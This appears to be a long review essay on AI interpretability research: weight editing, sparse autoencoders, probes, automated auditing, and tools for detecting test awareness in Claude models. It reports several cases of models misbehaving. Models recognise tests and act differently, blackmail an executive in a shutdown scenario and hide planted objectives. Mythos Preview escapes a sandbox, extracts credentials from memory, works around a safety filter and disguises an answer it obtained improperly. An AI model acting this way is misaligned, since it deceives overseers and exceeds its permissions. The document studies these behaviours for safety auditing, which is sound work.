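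Astra could read and rewrite the weights in a programming environment, and it had practice problems from the training sets of two maths benchmarks, according to *GPT-6徒手“修”好千问小模型，AI开始动别人的脑子了* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The researchers interpret the result to mean that strong models can treat raw weights as code, diagnosing a fault and patching it. If so, this is a kind of interpretability in which an AI system does the interpreting. But an agent with practice problems can also try one edit after another and keep whatever raises the score, so a higher score alone does not show whether Astra understood the weights or found the edit by trial and error.

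Either way, the edit mostly let the model use an ability it already had. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that, on 93% of the problems, the unedited model repeated itself until it ran out of space when it reasoned at length. The edit reduced that to 33.1%. With long reasoning switched off, the default setting, the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% in an independent rerun. Astra also edited Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops, but its maths score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

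This was an unhobbling, in plex's terms, but a modest one, because a user could have gotten the same score by leaving one setting unchanged. The Gemma result better indicates what weight editing can add when there is no obvious fault to repair.

### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI has now arranged to use interpretability during its training runs. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would bring in outside researchers from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

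*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which the startup Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals with Goodfire's own software. OpenAI says their main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Depending on the assessment, the outside researchers may get access to model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and training data, and may speak with the staff responsible.

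Goodfire's role differs from that of the other assessors. Apollo, for example, is sending a team of six for four months to test specific claims, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, although he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive.

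The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which reportedly turned it down. OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with the startup several times over the summer, while staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The price is poor evidence of what interpretability has delivered, but the circumstances are more informative because they suggest that OpenAI wanted help explaining failures that had already happened.

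Faster debugging is also one of the ways Hobbhahn and Chan say interpretability could improve capabilities. OpenAI says the purpose is safety, but a quick diagnosis saves the same time whether the fault is deception or a bad batch of data. Goodfire's publications could show how much time is saved if they include how long each diagnosis took and how long OpenAI's staff needed for similar faults before Goodfire arrived.

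## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Goodfire's probes and Anthropic's persona vectors require someone to choose a concept first. The more ambitious aim of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was to list the concepts inside a model without knowing them in advance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and published a large set of them, called Gemma Scope, for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. The team then compared SAEs with ordinary probes on a practical task. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) reported that the probes performed better and that the team would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

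### What the loss measures

Gemma Scope's SAEs work like the basic version described earlier, which rewrites activations x as feature values f and rebuilds them as x̂, but with a different penalty. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the loss as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is still the reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of nonzero features, and λ is the penalty for each one, however strongly it is active. These SAEs also learn a threshold for each feature and set the feature to zero when it is below that threshold. Some of the team's SAEs had about 131,000 features.

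For much of 2024, the team considered one SAE design better than another if it reconstructed the activations more accurately with the same number of active features. The team used this measure because nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against.

But an SAE with a lower loss can give a worse description of the model. Suppose a model represents "animal" as one direction and "cat" as another, and texts about cats activate both. An SAE that learns the two directions separately reconstructs these activations perfectly with two features, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. Another SAE replaces the "cat" direction with the sum of the two. It also reconstructs the activations perfectly, but with only one feature and a penalty of λ. Training favours the second SAE, although its "animal" feature no longer activates on texts about cats. A researcher who used that feature to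 find texts about animals would miss those about cats. Smith and colleagues list this problem, called feature absorption, among the known flaws of SAEs.

Researchers can measure how much an SAE misses by testing it on artificial data whose true features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

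Interpretability scores can mislead too. Researchers usually have a language model describe each feature, test how well the description predicts when the feature is active, and average the results over all the features. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE could get an excellent average even if most of the features active on a typical text were meaningless. This could happen if, out of 100,000 features, 96,000 each responded to one particular pair of words, while the other 4,000 did nearly all the reconstruction and made no sense to anyone. The team recommends giving more weight to features that are active more often.

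### The harmful-intent test

The team wanted a task that people outside interpretability care about and that has a measurable result. It chose detecting harmful intent in chatbot prompts, partly because it thought SAEs might have an advantage there. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this, and should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

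The training data combined harmful requests from one public benchmark with harmless instructions from another. To make the data harder, the team added jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. It also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The team used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 similar ones for validation. It also tested the probes out of distribution, meaning on 3,850 prompts unlike the training examples. These came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and different ways of making requests harmless, such as asking for synonyms.

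All the probes read activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary probe scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one essentially every time on the training and validation prompts, and about 99.9% of the time on the unfamiliar ones.

The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit it and did well on the validation prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team wondered whether its SAEs had been trained on too few real conversations, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

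The result was the opposite of what the team had predicted. To see whether the SAE was losing information, the researchers trained ordinary probes on the reconstruction x̂ instead of x. For the original Gemma Scope SAE, the score fell by less than 0.002 on the validation prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. So the SAE had failed to reconstruct something useful for generalising. The team suggested other explanations, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that an SAE may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones. It guessed that several of these were true, and was no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have won.

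A commenter thought the test was unfair because a probe trained on labelled examples is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have defined, whereas an SAE might find the model's own, slightly different concept. The commenter suggested predicting what the model itself would do, such as whether it would refuse. That would better test whether SAEs describe the model correctly, but it would not help a company that needs to detect harmful prompts, because the company can use the ordinary probe.

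The sparse autoencoder also helped the ordinary probe by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the data, one of the best features for telling the two classes apart seemed to respond to question marks. The team looked at the prompts and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, so the ordinary probe could not rely on them.

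The team changed its plans because its failure on one task fit a wider pattern. Other groups had reported similar disappointments when using SAEs to steer models and to make them forget dangerous knowledge, and Apollo Research had found that ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

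### AxBench and later tests

Much of the outside evidence came from Stanford. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other methods at detecting concepts and at steering, again on Gemma 2 models. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a language model wrote texts that included it. The detection test also contained traps, texts that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model had to answer an ordinary request while working in the concept, and a language model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (a), following the request (b) and fluency (c). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

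score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept gets zero.

Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. Simple methods were best at detection, such as taking a difference of averages, the calculation behind persona vectors. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope's own features. The simple methods needed labelled examples, but only 144 per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate.

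The poor scores could mean that the features were bad or that their labels were wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the second possibility by replacing the automatic labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and matched each feature to the tag it predicted best. They discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but still scored below prompting.

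Labels were therefore part of the problem, and *AxBench* probably underestimated SAEs. But the fix requires labelled data, and the main attraction of SAEs is that they don't need it. The result also shows what the best features can do, and someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that none of those features matches it. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is an unfair comparison, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. That matters for judging what SAEs have learned about the model, but not for choosing a method.

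*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes in conditions that might favour them, such as scarce data or wrong labels. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of other probes did not consistently improve on that set alone. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors, so their finding is not fully independent of the harmful-intent result. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative, and then the advantage disappeared. It also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

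There are exceptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested whether SAE features help match an item in one formal language with its counterpart in another. The table shows how much better or worse SAE features scored than two alternatives, ordinary dense representations and comparing the text directly:

| Task | Against dense representations | Against text comparison |
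|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle (proof languages) | +0.034 | +0.152 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | +0.141 | +0.172 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | +0.303 | +0.166 |
| Code in seven programming languages | −0.058 to +0.007 | −0.067 to −0.013 |

The gains on proofs are large. On code, SAE features lost to plain text comparison in every language.

### What SAEs are still good for

The question-mark feature is a good example of where SAEs help. Nobody was looking for a difference in punctuation, and the team doubted it would have noticed one using only ordinary probes. Because the fault is in the data, a developer could look for such patterns using an SAE for a small open model before training a large one. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults without SAEs, by searching ordinary text for the passages that activated a linear probe most strongly.

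SAEs have also helped researchers discover facts about models. Two researchers supervised by the DeepMind team were studying hallucination when they found features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model could recall facts about. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar names, or say that it didn't know the answer to easy questions. More generally, the team concludes that SAEs are powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

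Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, thought this left out their most valuable use, which is when no dataset can separate the concept of interest from another one. In his experiment, the classifier relied on gender, and SAE features let the researchers remove that reliance without labelled data that isolated gender. Marks estimated that about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding unanticipated problems, and that most comes from overseeing a model's thinking in cases like this. He conceded that deleting gendered words had also worked well in his experiment, which made it weaker evidence for SAEs, but he still thought the argument held for harder cases.

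Marks had never expected SAEs to reveal a model's true concepts. He regarded them as a form of clustering loosely tied to the model's mechanisms, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, crude interpretability should be useful already. He acknowledged that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had more reason to change their minds.

### The pragmatic approach

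By December 2025 the team had turned this and other experience into a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start a project by choosing a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then find a proxy task for it.

Google DeepMind gives an example close to the problem Marks described. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as signs that the model is in a training environment. The researchers' long-term goal was to control what a model learns from such data. As a proxy for this goal, they put a misleading cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several methods failed, they succeeded by removing the directions that represent the unwanted concept from the model's activations.

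Exploratory projects can find their proxy task later. Two researchers wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length, and took these steps:

1. They compared the next-token probabilities of a reasoning model with those of the base model from before that training. The two mostly agreed, but differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait".
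2. When they gave the base model the word "Wait" and let it continue, it was decent at going back to correct its reasoning.
3. They guessed that the base model already knew how to backtrack but not when.
4. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. It recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The hybrid was the proxy task, and the researchers thought of it only after they had a hypothesis. The team asks for this kind of check because it could have failed. It trusts a feature more if steering with it changes behaviour as predicted than if the only evidence is that its top examples look right. The team also sets a deadline for exploration and suggests extending it only once if no proxy task has turned up.

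Under the policy, researchers should also try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probes, reading the model's written reasoning and prefill attacks. They should design something more complicated only after these have failed. A prefill attack forces a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. The team reports that prefill attacks were the best method for extracting secrets from models.

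The team bases the policy on lessons from many research projects, with its work on SAEs as one case study. It says it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and progressed much more slowly than it could have. Research on SAEs boomed after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, but over the next six months the team learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. It found designs that reduced the reconstruction error, but did not know how much error was acceptable or how useful a reduction was. The team also says that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as "this is a test". On Claude Sonnet 4.5, a simple steering direction did better.

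Proxy tasks can have the same weakness as reconstruction error if they don't resemble the real problem. The team prefers to study worrying behaviour in real models, but one commenter thought researchers would learn more from models altered to resemble future ones. Prefill attacks, for example, may work only because current models don't check for them, so researchers could teach a model about such attacks and see whether they still work. Someone who was evidently one of the post's authors replied that this made sense for narrow tests, but doubted that open-ended exploration of altered models would reveal much about real ones.

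### Discovery without a plan

The commenter who brought up Newton and Darwin, called Richard by others in the thread, thought the policy would steer people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries. He wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and considered mechanistic interpretability one of roughly two robustly good areas of AI safety. He worried that the pragmatic version might mostly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

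Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March report, evidently wrote the main reply. He said that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that such work could substantially reduce the risk from AI. Richard was not convinced that incremental work, even taken together, would reliably reduce that risk. Another commenter observed that until recently, curiosity had also driven the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

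Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic offers some evidence for Richard's side. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not particularly helpful before then. In one project, his team spent a month or two exploring what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in activation space that seemed to represent the character, and only then turned to practical questions such as whether strengthening it makes a model harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project. The DeepMind team grants this, but notes that Lindsey's group has advantages most researchers lack. It has excellent judgment and is among the first to study the internals of new frontier models, where there is a lot to find.

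### Scores without understanding

Another objection is that comparing methods on tasks selects for whatever raises the score. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh points out that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying internals but compete with black-box methods that don't require it. Work survives this competition if it scores well, whether or not it explains anything. One of the essay's examples is Activation Oracles, which answer questions about a model's internal state from its activations. The essay grants that they may be useful, but considers them closer to a learned interface than to an explanation of a mechanism. It asks researchers to be honest about whether they are pursuing understanding or a metric.

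The DeepMind team answers that a task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. This prediction tests the claim when it is specific and would not also follow from other explanations.

It is harder to guarantee for a whole benchmark. The team's favourite example is the game in which researchers try to discover a model's hidden goal. The team concedes in a footnote that the players had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents, so some winning solutions amounted to searching the text for the right document rather than understanding the model. Yogesh's objection therefore applies even to carefully designed tasks. But reconstruction error had the same flaw, since the team could reduce it without learning what SAEs were useful for.

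### Was the failure foreseeable?

One of the harshest comments on the December post is evidently by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, since the commenter links to one of his articles as their own more recent commentary. The commenter calls the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. The commenter had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety because of doubts about mechanistic interpretability.

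In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) blame the field's failure to explain AI behaviour on a flawed founding assumption. They also say that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. Their claim overstates what happened, because the March report covered only SAEs and listed other interpretability projects that the team would take up instead.

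Hendrycks doubted the ambitious programme in 2021, and the team has since given up on near-complete reverse-engineering. But his doubt was general, and he did not predict which methods would fail. Linear probes, which also read a model's internals, did almost perfectly on the task where SAEs struggled.

It is easier to argue that the team could have found out sooner. The harmful-intent test needed a trained SAE, a 9-billion-parameter model, and about 8,900 prompts. Gemma Scope came out in summer 2024, so the team could perhaps have had its answer six months earlier. It could have run a similar test on older SAEs before that, but a bad result would have been easy to blame on flaws that the next design might fix.

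## Safety audits of Claude models

People who audit a new model for safety often have no labelled examples of what they are looking for, unlike the Google DeepMind researchers who tested for harmful intent. Auditors also want to find problems that nobody has thought to test for.

Much of the public evidence on such audits comes from Anthropic's work on its own Claude models. The company trains the models, controls who can see their internals and chooses which transcripts to publish. Outsiders can repeat some of the experiments on open-weight models, but not the ones on Claude.

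### The auditing game

In 2025 Marks and his colleagues planted a problem in a model and tested whether auditors could find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how they trained the model to believe that the reward models used in training have a fixed set of biases. The model learned to satisfy those biases and to hide this objective from users. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model tended to put chocolate in banana bread.

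Four teams investigated the model without knowing anything about its objective, and three identified it. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model.

The game is good evidence that auditors with deep access can uncover a hidden objective. But the winners could search the training data for suspicious documents as well as run SAEs, so their success is weak evidence of how much SAEs add to a text search. When auditors suspect a real model of having a hidden objective, there may be no such documents to find.

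### Replacing the auditors with an agent

A game with four teams gives only four results, and players cannot repeat it once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

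Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from example conversations. The team then trained all of them not to confess. Half received a milder form of this training, and the rest received a tougher form that also penalised confessions.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. A higher success rate with one tool therefore means that the auditor found the hidden behaviour more often within the same limits.

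| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefill attacks, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

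The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts at once. Without it, the agent often didn't use the tools or used them badly. In two thirds of the investigations where the agent could have prompted the model to continue raw text, it never did.

The five white-box tools were most useful on the easiest quarter of the models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. The tools raised average success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the tougher training. SAEs gave little benefit on any group. Steering towards honesty hurt performance because the steered models often produced false confessions, and the agent used its budget investigating them.

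SAEs did help with one behaviour. Some models gave sceptical answers about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. Two black-box tools found it in 15 of 16.

Sometimes the agent had useful evidence but could not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests. Its SAE features referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such evidence. But the benchmark should also have favoured white-box tools, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave clear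 traces in a model's activations, and black-box tools still performed better.

Black-box tools depend on what a model reveals in its output. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an audit in which an agent had to identify clinical biases planted in models. The agent's success with black-box tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. The case for interpretability is therefore strongest for models whose written reasoning omits their actual reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests, in which black-box access was insufficient.

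### When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test

Anthropic faced a real problem of this kind with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised when it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave differently in real use, and researchers cannot detect the difference from its test scores.

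Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to measure the difference by steering. The researchers collected directions in activation space related to tests and fakery. Some were SAE features, including one for "fake or suspicious content". Others came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real scenario. The team subtracted one direction at a time and ran the tests again. Many of the tests were honeypots, scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave.

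| Test | Model mentioned testing | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest rate with a direction subtracted | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The often-quoted figure of about 8% is right, but it is the highest rate for any direction tried, on one set of prompts. Most directions gave between zero and 5%. Even the highest rate was below the previous model's ordinary rate of 11%, although with 100 prompts this difference could easily be chance.

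Strong steering can damage a model, which might be enough to make it misbehave. To check this, the team subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions. Another possible explanation is that a direction for "this is a test" also contains something about ethical behaviour, so that subtracting it removes both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features referred to good or bad conduct, but could not rule it out.

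In one scenario, the model worked for a company and had been sharing the company's techniques with students, which a coming scan would reveal. The unsteered model refused to delete the incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With one direction subtracted from its activations, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. But the steered model deleted the files without any written reasoning, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves. The steering may have made it worse at thinking things through.

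The team also looked for the effect without steering, in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the strength of the test-related features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so recognising tests explained at most a small part of the variation in misbehaviour. The earlier version was more sensitive to steering than the final one, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

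This is the best example so far of interpretability improving a release audit. The model could have scored zero because it behaved well, because it was good at spotting tests, or through some mix of the two, and steering narrowed those possibilities. Anthropic recommended making white-box audits a standard part of testing and writing more realistic tests.

### Activation verbalizers and Claude Mythos Preview

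For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to take the activations for one token and write a short summary of their meaning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair the verbalizer with a second model, the reconstructor:

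activations h → description → rebuilt activations ĥ

Training favours descriptions that let the reconstructor bring ĥ close to h.

A natural language autoencoder, like an SAE, can reconstruct activations well without describing them accurately. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. The verbalizer normally learns first from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. The researchers replaced these guesses with implausible statements. After training, the altered system reconstructed the activations nearly as accurately as the normal one, although 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. The two halves of such a system can evidently develop a code that lets them reconstruct activations but misleads a human reader.

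In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details, and treats a concept as well supported only if it appears repeatedly, preferably across several tokens. This is a reasonable guard against random inventions, but it does not help if the verbalizer has learned a consistent bias.

The auditors applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies in their automated tests, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. They found signs that the model recognised a test in 7.6% of its turns, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In most of the clear cases, the model's text did not mention being tested. For comparison, they found such signs in seven of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic employees' ordinary coding sessions, or roughly 0.3%.

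The contrast is large, but the two sets differ in more than whether they were tests. The audits were far more dramatic, with threatened shutdowns and a request to buy enriched uranium. Anthropic notes that false alarms may be more common in high-stakes conversations. A separate probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

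Subtracting test-related directions made an early version of Mythos Preview more willing to help users with harmful requests and, to a lesser extent, to follow harmful instructions from whoever had deployed it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

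The experiment cannot show whether recognising tests had little to do with those behaviours or the subtraction removed only some of the recognition. The team had to keep the steering weak, at about a tenth of the typical size of the activations, because much stronger steering made the model's output degenerate.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions much more often than its predecessors that it is being tested, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has found only modest effects on behaviour so far.

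Verbalizers may also help auditors find hidden motives. According to Noqta (2026), agents with natural language autoencoders identified these motives 12–15% of the time on an automated benchmark, compared with under 3% for agents without the tool. Even with it, agents failed at least 85% of the time.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a tool that needs less compute and produces lists of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The lists are meant to show which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

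Suppose that raising one neuron's activation by 0.1 raises the model's score for "France" by 0.2 in one text and by 0.4 in another. The slopes are 2 and 4, and their average is 3. The J-lens averages such slopes over 1,000 texts, for every number in a layer and for all later positions:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activations at a middle layer, h_final is those at the last layer, and W is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final activations into token scores. Averaging matters because an activation may raise a word's score for reasons specific to one text. Once J is known, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer and the usual final step.

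Anthropic tried the lens on a well-known test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. While the model was still reading the emails, the lens's top words included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words like "fake" and "fictional". The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, or 7%.

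This is close to the 8–9% from the earlier steering experiments on the same model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, cautions that removing these directions may just stop the model from writing words like "test". A model's decision depends on the reasoning it has already written, so leaving out those words could change the decision. The reviewer still expected some real effect, because the unsteered model never attempted blackmail in the about 52 responses that did not mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to cause blackmail 7% of the time, three or four of those responses should have contained an attempt.

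Anthropic calls the part of the activations that the lens can express the J-space. When the researchers averaged a model's activations for a concept and split the result into the parts inside and outside the J-space, the part inside held a median of only 6–7% of the variance, so the lens could not express most of it.

The visible part has an outsized effect on what the model says. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped its choice for another inside the activations. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping only the rest. An auditor who wants to know what a model could report about its own reasoning can therefore learn a lot from a small part of the activations.

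A dangerous behaviour might not pass through the J-space. The researchers found that models do routine processing outside it, and they warn that a harmful behaviour might become routine with enough training. The lens also has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and some concepts may not appear at all.

The researchers also applied the lens to the model from the auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the question was 17 times 23, and never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older method called the logit lens, which skips the averaging of slopes, found neither word. The result suggests that auditors could have found a strong lead without the training data. But the researchers already knew which two words to count, whereas a team in the original game would have had to notice them among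 more ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

The lens can also change how auditors interpret an answer. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability news and received fabricated results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Its reply left this out and described invented progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, so it had apparently taken them for an attack, whereas the text alone might suggest that it was protecting Anthropic's reputation. Suspecting an attack explains why the model left out the news, but not why it invented progress.

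There is little outside evidence yet on whether the lens beats simpler methods. A commenter on the review tested it on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, and a method that only counts words in the transcript scored 0.690, where 0.5 is chance. The gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

### Investigating unauthorised actions

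Anthropic has also used these tools to investigate things its models did without permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* lists several incidents involving early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model escaped a restricted environment and then posted its method on public websites. In another, it was asked to stop one evaluation job but also stopped others.

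Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. After the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched the files for credentials, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. While it did this, SAE features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Anthropic took this to mean that the model registered the danger, but found no clear evidence that it represented the action as wrong.

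Turning one of these features up or down does not reliably prevent such behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the feature for unsafe code, the model searched for credentials less often and more often refused to continue. When they blocked it, the model never considered the memory search and tried to do the task by ordinary means, whereas blocking a simple warning should have made the model more aggressive. In other settings, strengthening such a feature moderately made the bad action more common, and only stronger steering led to refusals. Anthropic suspects that these features represent both the forbidden action and its badness, so that slight strengthening makes the model think of the action and greater strengthening makes it object.

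Steering an early version along emotion-related directions such as "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less before acting. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them less common.

The tools sometimes give conflicting results. In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a setting that would skip permission checks. The model agreed with the filter, then left a place in its script where the user could add the setting. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic thinks the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. That may be correct, but the evidence leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

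In one of the worst cases, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, but the model ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. It submitted the answer anyway and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion, reasoning in writing that the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight". An auditor could have caught this from the written record, without an SAE. The model's internals helped show whether the original search was deliberate. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active only after the answer appeared.

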